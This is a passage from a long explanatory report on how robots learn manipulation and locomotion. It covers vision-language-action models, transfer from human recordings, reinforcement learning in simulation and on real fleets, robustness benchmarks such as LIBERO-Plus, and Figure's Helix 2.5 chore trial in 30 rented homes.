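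Zhang and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to vision. When they trained models on robot data without changing the part that processes images, one model's success rate on SimplerEnv fell from 48% to 24% and another's from 55% to 13%. Keeping the word representations fixed made little difference. To check whether the simulated pictures were to blame, they trained another model to predict robot movements from photographs of real scenes. Its later success rate stayed at about 28% when only the language part could change, but rose to 45.7% when the visual part could change too. Apparently, a model needs different visual features to open a drawer than to describe one. Dreyfus similarly claimed that practice changes how things look to people.

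Other researchers put more weight on the starting model. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also found that random starting parameters gave much worse results, but in its experiments stronger vision-language models generally did lead to better policies. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* that changing the original model too much before robot training weakened the resulting policy. Smaller adjustments through a limited set of added parameters worked better. π0.7's designers took a similar precaution. Errors from an untrained action expert can damage what a vision-language model has already learned, so they prevented those errors from changing the larger model and trained it instead to predict movements as a sequence of codes.

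These findings are compatible if a policy needs what the model learned from the web but has to adapt part of it, especially its vision. Continuing to train on web data during robot training seems to matter less. Kadam and Parsa report that in experiments with π0.5, this mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Data from other robots and places improved performance in unfamiliar homes more.

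### Learning from people's hands

Recordings of robots are expensive, while people handle objects all day. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn directly from people. Volunteers did household tasks while wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software tracked 17 points on each hand, and the researchers used these to calculate how the hand moved. They then treated the person as another kind of robot when training the model. The recordings did not clearly show how far each hand was open, so the model still had to learn from robots when to close the gripper.

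The researchers trained π0.5 further on an equal mix of these human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. Each task included something that only the human recordings showed, such as a new home or the idea of sorting eggs by color. Three to five hours of human recordings per task were enough to make a difference.

| What was new | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|
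| Spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar objects on a table to clear | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by color | 57% | 78% |

How much the human recordings helped depended on how varied the model's earlier robot training had been. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had trained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the variety in their robot data. The recordings didn't help at none or a quarter but helped considerably at three quarters or more, where adding data from other kinds of robot increased the gain. On the dresser task, the recordings didn't improve performance until the model had trained on more than half of the variety.

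The model's internal activity suggests a reason. In models with little robot training, human and robot recordings produced separate patterns, but the patterns overlapped more as the variety of robot data increased. A model trained on many robot arms picking up many cups may learn what those movements have in common and then treat a human hand as another example. The evidence comes from one model and four tasks, so it doesn't establish a general threshold.

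Recordings of people were nearly as useful as recordings of the robot itself for the eggs and the dresser, but less useful for clearing the table, where the robot scored 25% with human recordings and 65% with robot recordings. In that task, human recordings had much the same effect as recordings from a different robot, which also helped but couldn't replace recordings of the robot itself.

People born without arms can understand arm movements they have never made, but nobody has shown that watching enables them to make those movements with another limb. The robots in this experiment were able to turn what they saw into action because they had already learned to control their own arms and because the recordings included measured hand positions as well as pictures.

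### Are these robots really embodied?

In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, the roboticists Hoffmann and Patni (2025) call a robot arm with a large model attached "weakly embodied". In their view, behavior comes from the interaction of a controller, a body and its surroundings, and a well-designed body reduces what the controller has to do. In extreme cases, a machine can walk with no motors, sensors or computer, because the shape and weight of its legs are enough. Systems built on large models leave nearly everything to the controller and use the body as a device for carrying out its commands.

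This leads them to an unflattering explanation of cross-embodiment transfer. If bodies shape thinking, one model shouldn't be able to control very different robots, and they argue that it can only because researchers have hidden the differences. In the systems they examined, from 2022 to 2024, the model typically received camera images and chose where the gripper should go, three to ten times a second. It had no information about joints or about the forces between the gripper and the object. They expect that the more of each body a shared model represents, the less one robot can learn from another.

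π0.7 answers part of this. In the shirt-folding test, it received the angles of the joints and commanded the joints directly, at 20 commands a second, and it adapted its grasp to the larger arms. In another test, it had learned to put a shirt in a bag from a two-armed robot that used one arm to hold the bag open. On a taller robot with one arm, it lowered the shirt in from above. A system that had simply hidden the differences between bodies would have had no reason to change its method.

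But the bodies were still fairly similar: all were jointed arms with two-fingered grippers, a much smaller range than the cars, drones and walking robots that Hoffmann and Patni discuss. Transfer also became harder as the bodies became less alike, as Hoffmann and Patni would predict. All the company's recent models did well at setting a table after training on several kinds of robot, but π0.5 did very poorly when it had to transfer a skill from a large robot to a small one. The comparison shows that better training can make transfer work between less similar bodies, but it doesn't show that this has no limit.

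#### Adding touch

π0.7 still has no sense of touch, which supports the charge that its embodiment is shallow. Hoffmann and Patni see particular obstacles here. There is no supply of touch on the internet to learn from, readings depend on the particular hand and sensor, and feeling an object usually requires moving the fingers over it.

Several groups have since added touch sensors to policies of this kind, with large gains on some tasks. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compared robots with touch sensors to robots with wrist cameras. The robots with touch sensors were better at finding an object in an opaque bag (81.7% versus 50.0%) and at wiping a whiteboard (71.7% versus 46.7%). They also did better at inserting a plug, but that difference could be due to chance. Both sets of robots also had other cameras, so the touch sensors replaced only the close-up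 view.

In *τ* (2026), removing touch from a policy cut its success on complete tasks from 71.25% to 28.75%. The policy still picked up the objects every time, so vision was enough for grasping, and touch mattered for the later steps. Similarly, when language models that control robots fail, they usually reach the right object but go wrong at the moment of contact.

It also helps to train a robot to predict what it will feel, as people do with the load on their fingers when they carry a mug. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy trained on human demonstrations that included touch. It succeeded 70% of the time on five tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb. Success fell to 42% when the researchers kept the touch sensors but removed the training to predict future touch, and to 26% when they removed touch entirely.

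A touch sensor doesn't help if the policy ignores it, however. In *TacPAC* (2026), one policy with touch succeeded on 22% of trials, while π0.5, using vision alone, succeeded on 36%. The best policy with touch reached 64%. *TacInno* (2026) tested whether policies used touch by replacing their real signals with a constant one that meant "no contact". One policy, FTP-1, lifted a can in 94% of trials with real signals and 80% with the constant one, and it lifted a bottle more often with the constant signal. Another policy's success rate on the can fell from 88% to zero, so it clearly relied on touch, but even with real signals it lifted the can slightly less often than FTP-1.

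#### Carried along by someone else

Hoffmann and Patni also object to robots learning from recordings at all. They cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in darkness except for sessions in an apparatus. One kitten walked around, and its movements pulled a second kitten along in a small carriage, so that both saw much the same things. Later, only the kittens that had walked could place their paws correctly by sight, avoid an apparent drop and blink at approaching objects. Hoffmann and Patni argue that a robot that learns from teleoperation is like the kitten in the carriage, because someone else decides what it does.

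Unlike the kitten in the carriage, which had no access to the commands that moved the other kitten's muscles, the robot has recordings that include the commands behind each movement. But it still can't try something and see what happens. If a demonstrator always grips a mug firmly, the recordings never show how loose a grip can be before the mug slips.

π0.7 is only partly open to this objection, because its data also includes many attempts that earlier models made on their own, with their failures labeled. Ai and colleagues trained a version without these attempts, and it did worse on every espresso, laundry and box-building task they compared, especially in how much it finished per hour. Some of those earlier models had themselves improved through practice, so π0.7 gained from trial and error that other models had carried out.

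## How do robots learn to balance, walk and improve by practice?

Unlike learning from recordings, reinforcement learning lets a robot try a movement and see what happens, in simulation or on a physical body. Engineers rely on this method for balance and walking, which happen too fast for a person to steer by remote control. They also use it to make robot arms faster and more reliable than demonstrations alone have made them.

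### Why balance cannot wait for deliberation

A standing robot behaves roughly like an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the ankles. Suppose its center of mass is at height *l* and it leans by a small angle *θ*. Gravity then speeds up the lean in proportion to the lean itself:

*θ*″ = (*g*/*l*) *θ*

Here *θ*″ is the acceleration of the lean and *g* is 9.81 meters per second squared. If nothing pushes back, a fall that is under way grows exponentially:

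*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ exp(*t*/*τ*), with *τ* = √(*l*/*g*)

For a center of mass 1 meter up, *τ* is about 0.32 seconds, so the lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds (*τ* ln 2). At that rate, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 23 degrees in one second.

A slow model can choose where a robot walks, but a much faster system has to keep it upright. A humanoid that waited half a minute for GPT-6 Astra to choose a movement would fall before the choice was made. Even π0.7, which leaves 0.3 to 0.5 seconds between action chunks, would let a lean grow to between 2.6 and 4.8 times its original size before it could respond to a new image.

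### Rewards, returns and thousands of copies

Designers usually build the reward for movement from several terms:

*r*ₜ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *r*ⱼ,ₜ

Each *r*ⱼ,ₜ measures one thing at moment *t*, such as how closely the robot matches a commanded speed or how far its torso tilts. The weights *w*ⱼ, which the designers choose, determine how much each one counts. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return, which is the total reward over an attempt:

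*R* = Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *r*ₜ

The discount *γ* is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Maximizing the return instead of the immediate reward matters when a robot stumbles. A sudden long step may lose points for jerky movement, but it prevents a fall that would end the attempt and all further reward.

Learning this takes many falls. Practicing on a physical robot would be slow and risky, as Gao and colleagues point out, so engineers train the policy on thousands of simulated copies of the robot at once. If 200,000 copies each practice for one simulated hour, the policy gains almost 23 years of experience.

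A simulator never matches a real body exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers give each simulated copy of the robot slightly different physics. They might vary the floor friction, the limb mass and the delay between a command and the motor's response. A way of walking that works only at one exact friction will fail in most copies, so training favors movements that work across the whole range. Delay matters because a falling robot leans further before its motors respond, so a policy trained only with instant responses will correct too little.

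### The balance layer in Helix 02

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot whose control system has three layers. The slowest interprets scenes and instructions such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". The middle layer uses cameras, touch sensors and joint readings to set targets for every joint 200 times a second. The fastest, called System 0, turns these targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. At that rate, a lean grows by only about 0.3% between commands.

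Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with System 0, a network of 10 million parameters, which is very small compared with language models. The company trained it entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with domain randomization. System 0 was trained to track over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, adapted to the robot's joints, so Figure didn't write separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching.

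The network receives only the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, not pictures or words, so whatever it has learned about balance did not come from descriptions. But its designers gave it a lot of information about human bodies, which fits Dreyfus's view that a learner needs something like a human body to pick up human ways of moving.

In Figure's main demonstration, the robot spends four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher. It carries dishes across a kitchen, closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the robot can combine walking with handling objects but not how reliably it does so.

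### Climbing, leaping and squeezing through

For *Robot Parkour Learning* (2023), researchers trained a policy in simulation with simple rewards, then tested it on obstacle courses with a physical four-legged robot. They ran ten trials for each skill at each level of difficulty.

| Obstacle | Size relative to the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing a 0.40-meter block | 1.53 times its height | 80% |
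| Leaping a 0.60-meter gap | 1.5 times its length | 80% |
| Crawling under a 0.20-meter barrier | 0.76 times its height | 90% |

Eight successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate of about 44% to 97%. The robot could also tilt its body to get through a slit narrower than itself. When it failed to climb a high block, it pushed itself away to make room for another run-up. Recovering from failure is one of the marks of know-how, and the robot learned to do this through practice, without anyone programming it.

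A year later, the robot in *PIE* (2024) climbed 0.75 meters, three times its own height, and leaped gaps of 1 meter. The researchers tested versions with parts of the system removed. One that did not estimate the height of its feet above the ground had trouble at edges. Another could not extract useful information from real depth images, which are messier than simulated ones, and almost never succeeded on any terrain.

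Vision was still a weak point in the more recent *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026), which compared two ways of preparing a robot for real depth images. Both used the same policy design, training terrains and simulated camera delay. One policy had trained on artificially corrupted images and then received raw images from the robot's cameras. Noise and missing values made the robot misjudge edges and heights, so it missed footholds and hit obstacles. The other policy received depth images that a separate model had estimated, and succeeded more often. Domain randomization had evidently not reproduced all the errors in real camera images.

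### Practice on real robots

Crumpled shirts and wet coffee grounds are harder to simulate than a stiff leg on a hard floor. For tasks that involve such materials, engineers usually start with a policy trained on demonstrations and let it practice on physical robots. Physical Intelligence did this with π∗0.6, a predecessor of π0.7.

The main difficulty is working out which action caused a success or failure. Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee grounds, into an espresso machine. The mistake may have been picking up the portafilter at the wrong angle much earlier.

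Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, explain how they deal with this. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large further penalty for failing, so quick successes score best. A second network, the value function *V*, learns to predict the remaining return from what the robot senses, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action *a*ₜ compares what happened over the next *N* steps with what the network had expected:

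*A*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + *V*(*o*ₜ₊ₙ) − *V*(*o*ₜ), where *n* = *N*

Suppose that just before the robot grasps the portafilter, the value function predicts 600 more steps to finish the task. Fifty steps later, the robot is holding the portafilter at a bad angle, and the prediction has risen to 700. The advantage is −50 − 700 + 600 = −150, so the grasp counts as a mistake even before the insertion fails. If a good grasp had lowered the prediction to 540, the advantage would have been +10.

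The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with each action marked as having a positive or negative advantage. During practice, an expert can take over by remote control to correct a mistake, and these corrections are always marked as positive. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies a positive advantage.

Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practiced without human corrections, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and their output rose by 50%. Building boxes took more practice, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round. Output fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. In a separate test, the researchers laid a T-shirt out so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After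 two rounds of practice, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

#### Fifteen minutes with a cable

Retraining a whole model is slow, so the company's next method leaves most of it unchanged. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes two small networks, an actor and a critic, that receive a compact summary of what the large model has computed about the scene. The actor also receives the large model's proposed movement and learns to adjust it. These networks are small enough for the robot to update them hundreds of times a second while it practices.

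To learn to plug in an Ethernet cable, the robot needed 15 minutes of practice data, collected over two hours. The median number of steps per attempt fell from 228 to 66, compared with 146 for people controlling the robot remotely. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations, so it can't have learned that speed just by copying them. Hoffmann and Patni's comparison with the kitten in the carriage doesn't fit this robot. But the robot practiced only the insertion, and had learned everything leading up to it in other ways.

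#### Learning as a fleet

Several robots can also practice at once and pool their data. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made juice and packed shoes. The robots practiced for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of data, and received updated versions of the policy as they worked. On the four longest tasks, the average score, which gave credit for each completed step, rose from 0.68 after training on demonstrations to 0.79 after reinforcement learning on stored recordings and 0.91 after live practice. A method that learned only from successful attempts during practice reached 0.73. This suggests that robots can also learn from failed attempts, although the two methods differed in other ways.

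*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses failures to choose what a policy practices. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the robots did at those moments, and it never imitates a failed action. The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials on two robots that had not contributed any data.

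| Task | Robots practicing | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting a phone away | 16 | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 20.8% | 1.7% |

The average failure rate fell from 19.0% to 2.67% with practice. The change for flowers is too small to be meaningful, since it is the difference between two failures and one. Six people who did the same tasks by remote control failed about 19% of the time on average. With only eight robots, the stool and phone-packing policies performed worse after practice than before. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not produce enough varied successes to match its failures.

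### Table tennis

Table tennis leaves players little time to think. Engineers have been building robots to play it since 1983, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*. The company's robot, Ace, learned to play rallies by reinforcement learning in simulation. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports nine sessions against eight current or recently ranked professionals between February and April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven of them, and every match against Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic team silver medalist, and Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world among women. Five of the sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires, but those against Hirano and Kihara had umpires.

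Ace reached this level partly because its engineers kept changing what it practiced. They added shots from real matches to the simulation and used match data to correct its models of how the ball flies and bounces. Stronger opponents left Ace less time to react, so the team added a reward for moving early to where it would hit the ball. Hirano later said Ace's shots were hard to predict because it "moves ahead quickly, stops, and then hits", which is much what the new reward encouraged. The professionals still put far more spin on the ball than Ace could.

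A humanoid playing table tennis has to keep its balance while it swings. The one in *HITTER* (2025) sustained rallies of up to 106 shots with people. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) separated the skill of hitting from the choice of where to hit. Their first policy learned to return simulated balls to a requested spot, then practiced in rallies against a copy of itself. The researchers then froze that policy and trained a second one to choose a target once per stroke. The second policy learned mostly from winning and losing points, with no reward for particular tactics.

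In simulation, the second policy won 89% of points against an opponent that always aimed at the center, 82% against one that aimed randomly, and 73% against one that aimed away from the other player. Both sides had identical strokes, so the difference came entirely from choosing better targets. A player with good strokes can evidently still lose by choosing poor targets, which is a reason to test the two abilities separately. The physical robot played complete games against a recreational player, with outside equipment tracking the ball and the person.

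### How similar is this to human practice?

These systems learn from better and worse outcomes. Dreyfus suggested that an animal might acquire its movements through actor-critic learning, and the robot that plugged in a cable used a version of this method. Nobody had to state a rule for the best way to hold the plug. Experience strengthened some of the robot's responses and weakened others, as it did for Dreyfus's expert driver.

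People still decide what counts as better. Amin and colleagues listed spilling the coffee among the critical mistakes, so it counted as a failure for π∗0.6. A person learning to carry a mug doesn't need such a list, because hot coffee hurts and a wet floor has to be mopped. During physical practice, people also had to judge each attempt and put everything back for the next one.

Robots can practice far more in simulation than any person could in real life, but engineers have to build the simulated world and keep correcting it. A child learning to walk gets much less practice, all of it with a real body on real floors. Ace needed data from real opponents before its simulated practice could prepare it for professionals.

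People also keep learning as they work, whereas engineers usually freeze a robot's parameters once training ends. A frozen policy can still correct a stumble because it responds to what the robot senses, but it won't improve however often the robot stumbles. Amin and colleagues retrained π∗0.6 between rounds of practice, each time starting again from the same general model with all the data collected so far. Wang and colleagues' robots learned more like a person does on the job, because their policy changed while they worked.

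Unlike people, robots can also share a skill without telling or showing each other how to do it. Engineers can copy the trained parameters from the robots that practiced into another robot with the same kind of body. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, two test robots that hadn't taken part in the practice packed phones successfully in 98.3% of trials.

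## Do learned skills carry over to new homes, objects and conditions?

Engineers can copy a trained policy into another robot, but that robot may have to work in a kitchen with higher counters, dimmer lights and a different dishwasher. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes getting even a simple task right in a new place or with new objects as a bigger challenge for robots than dexterity. In simulated tests from 2025, moving an object could cut a leading policy's success rate from above 90% to zero. By September 2026, a humanoid robot could make beds and fold towels in homes it had never entered, though it failed 44% of its attempts at household chores.

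Suppose a robot has learned to put a bottle in a basket, and the bottle always stood in the same spot. The robot may have learned the skill of locating the bottle, or it may only have memorized a routine of reaching for that spot. Both would succeed equally often until someone moved the bottle.

The robot should act differently when someone moves the bottle, replaces it or asks for a different one, but not when only the lighting, the wallpaper or the wording of the request changes. Researchers need to test both kinds of change, because a policy that ignored its instructions completely would be unaffected by rewording. New rooms and appliances change many things at once. An unfamiliar oven may have its handle in a different place, open in a different direction and reflect more light.

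### Small changes to a familiar test

Policies trained on LIBERO's simulated household tasks are usually tested on the same tasks, with the same objects and instructions and only slightly different starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes to the objects' appearance and position, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. It tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts at each task.

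OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had all scored above 90% on the original tasks. When the researchers moved the objects, OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero on a group of tasks where π0.5 still managed 38%. Small changes to the task were almost as damaging. The policies coped better with reworded instructions and with objects of a different color or size, but their mistakes suggest that they were often ignoring both the instructions and the objects' appearance. When a can of alphabet soup replaced the salad dressing they were supposed to pick up, the policies picked up the soup. When the dressing was removed, they closed the gripper on empty air where it usually stood. They also carried on as normal when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

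Zhou and colleagues conclude that high scores on LIBERO largely reflect memorization. That is a fair description of these policies, but it doesn't show that such networks can only memorize. A policy can match LIBERO's demonstrations as well by reaching for the usual spot as by finding the object. The Dreyfus brothers' imaginary mugs had the same flaw, because all their handles were on the right. More varied demonstrations should help. Kadam and Parsa report that variety mattered more than quantity for RT-1, an early policy trained on about 130,000 recordings from real robots.

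*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change to the same tasks. The table shows the success rates of two of the models.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Robot's starting position | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Arrangement of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% |
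| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |

Both policies were hurt most by changes to the robot arm's starting position and the camera's viewpoint, which a person would hardly notice. A camera on the robot's wrist helped, because it moves with the gripper and shows the object from close up. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored only 16.8% when the main camera moved. For several models, adding irrelevant objects to the scene did little harm, while moving the target did much more.

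OpenVLA-OFT seems to handle reworded instructions well, but Fei and colleagues suspected that it was making little use of the instructions. When they gave it none, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero because it tended to keep picking up the soup.

Newer policies do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model that succeeded on 87.8% of the altered LIBERO-Plus tasks, 2.1 percentage points more than π0.5, and on 98.2% of the original ones. The model succeeded 96.2% of the time when the arm started in an unfamiliar position. Its designers acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the problems caused by moving the camera or substantially rearranging the scene.

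A design that helps a robot handle one kind of change may not help with another. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies with and without a new design called JAM on 1,506 of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, each attempted once. In a policy built on the model Ovis-U1, JAM helped mainly when the camera had moved. On those tasks, the policy with JAM succeeded on 71 that the version without it failed, and failed on 9 that the other version completed. In a policy built on Wan, the figures for moved cameras were 31 and 28, and JAM helped most when the robot's starting position had changed.

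### What robots could do in February 2026

Simulated tests can vary one thing at a time, but they can't show which skills are good enough for real work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, assesses the best available robots on 14 tasks.

| Stage | Tasks | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection | Close to a person's for picking |
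| Pilot projects | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food | About 4 km/h or less indoors |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | About 4 times slower than a person for packages, 5 times for towels |
| Serious limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | Up to 2 times slower for plants, about 10 times for trash |
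| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich |

Robots were better at moving around than at handling objects, because moving around allows larger errors. A robot can be 10 centimeters off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking was the main exception. Warehouse robots handled thousands of kinds of object, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that more than 99% of attempts succeeded. But companies can design a warehouse around a robot, whereas a household robot has to work in the home as it is.

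Slowness mattered less, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and few people would mind if it took half an hour to fold the laundry while they were out.

Rivière and Denain considered transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and found that companies rarely demonstrated it. A Physical Intelligence robot could unlock a door, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. Among the household tasks, only laundry and tidying had good evidence of transfer. The most reliable results came from the least varied work. DYNA Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients, who accepted 99% of them. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, but the company reported folding success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans.

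Later results have filled some of these gaps. In April 2026, π0.7 folded shirts with unfamiliar robot arms and, with coaching, used an air fryer. The survey had also found no sign that Figure's humanoid could tidy outside the controlled setting of its demonstration. Seven months later, the company tested whether it could.

### Three chores in 30 rented homes

On September 17, 2026, Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a new model, Helix 2.5. A Korean guide to the company's write-up, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), sets out the design. The robot attempted three chores, 140 times each:

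- putting all of 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket
- folding four towels and putting them all in a basket
- making a bed, with two pillows and the duvet in place and the duvet spread flat

Figure had collected no data in these homes. An AI model and then people checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for the chores. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the bed in no fixed arrangement. The robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and an attempt failed if it ran over the time limit or a person had to step in for safety. The evaluation was also blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

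Figure calls the results "zero-shot", but only the homes and objects were new to the model. The company had trained a separate version for each chore, using data from other places.

The experiment also tested the value of Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people at work. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that contributors have uploaded more than 16 million videos. Helix 2.5 started from random parameters and trained on Index before it trained on the chores. A second policy had the same design and chore training but did not train on Index.

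| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Collecting toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The text of Figure's write-up gives the lower total as 9%, although 35 successes in 420 attempts is 8.3%. Either way, the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

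This is strong evidence that recordings of people can help a robot in unfamiliar homes. In the experiment by Kareer and colleagues, such recordings helped only models that had already trained on varied robot data. Helix 2.5 had no earlier robot training, so a very large collection of human recordings may be able to substitute for it. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, though in a collection of that size 1.90% could still include many examples of a chore.

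The comparison doesn't show whether Index is a better starting point than a vision-language model, which Figure's previous system, Helix 02, used, because the other policy was trained from scratch. The 56% success rate also doesn't show how much the unfamiliar homes mattered. Helix 02 had about the same success rate on the same chores in a place where it had trained, with twice as much data for those chores, so many of Helix 2.5's failures may come from the difficulty of the chores. Testing Helix 2.5 in homes where it had trained would help settle this. In the totals, a robot that missed one toy under the sofa also counts the same as one that picked up nothing.

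Figure also trained models on one, two, four and eight times as much Index data. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting a robot's next action, and the first three results predicted the fourth very closely. This is encouraging for the company's plan to collect more data, but the test measured prediction error, not whether robots completed chores.

Competitors were unimpressed by Figure AI's results. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) quotes Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, as saying that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, argued that the results prove imitation learning doesn't generalize, because a system that generalizes would work every time. Most people would also fail that test. Zhao's point is harder to dismiss, because a household robot works around children,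 pets and breakable things.

Sunday Robotics had reported that its model, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's result, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. A robot with a 99.1% success rate would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, so the number of items per attempt doesn't explain the gap by itself. But the items also differed, and each company ran its own tests.

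### Twenty steps in a row

A robot can be good at every step of a chore and still often fail to finish it. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, the robot would finish a twenty-step chore 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. A success rate of 56% over twenty steps implies about 97% per step (0.56^(1/20) ≈ 0.971). Finishing 95% of the time would require about 99.7% per step.

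Robots are even more likely to fail at longer chores. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that Helix 02's four-minute demonstration involved 61 consecutive actions. If each action had a 98% chance of success, a robot would complete such a sequence 29% of the time.

The same arithmetic changes how Figure's results compare. Collecting toys had the lowest success rate, at 40%, but it involved about 14 objects, which implies about 94% success per toy. The 62% success rate for four towels implies about 89% per towel. The robot may have been more reliable with each toy than with each towel, although a towel also takes more movements.

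Recovery can matter more than avoiding mistakes. If a robot notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the chance of getting through a step rises from *p* to

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

A robot that makes a mistake on one step in ten and never recovers will complete a twenty-step task 12% of the time. If it repairs four out of five mistakes, each step succeeds 98% of the time and the whole task 67% of the time, the same as for a robot that makes a mistake on one step in fifty and never recovers. The 97% success rate per step calculated from Figure's trial already includes any recoveries the robot made.

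In practice, a poor grasp can make later steps harder, a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first, and some errors, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. Retrying also takes time, and Figure allowed only one minute per toy.

### Where robots show the four marks of know-how

Success under varied conditions is clearest in warehouses, where the objects vary but the workspace doesn't. Helix 2.5 partly met this standard in homes. It did all three chores with unfamiliar objects and furniture, but 极客公园 remarks that the homes still looked like well-lit show homes. The policies in the 2025 LIBERO tests mostly did not meet it, since many failed when an object or the camera was moved.

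The best evidence of correction during a movement still comes from walking and balancing robots, which respond to a push within a fraction of a second. In household chores, corrections are slower and look more like recovery after a failed attempt. 腾讯科技 describes Helix 2.5 stepping back, changing its stance or walking around the bed when a grasp or fold went wrong. In one video, it missed the last toy and tried again from another angle, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Such a robot can recover at least some of the time, unlike one whose policy closes the gripper on empty air and continues.

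Recognizing limits is the weakest of the four marks. Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan does this within its narrow job, calling for a person when it can't handle an item. The policies that acted on a string of random letters show no sign of recognizing their limits. In Figure's trial, people watched the robot and stepped in when they judged it unsafe to continue.

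## What goes wrong when an AI plans or advises without practical know-how?

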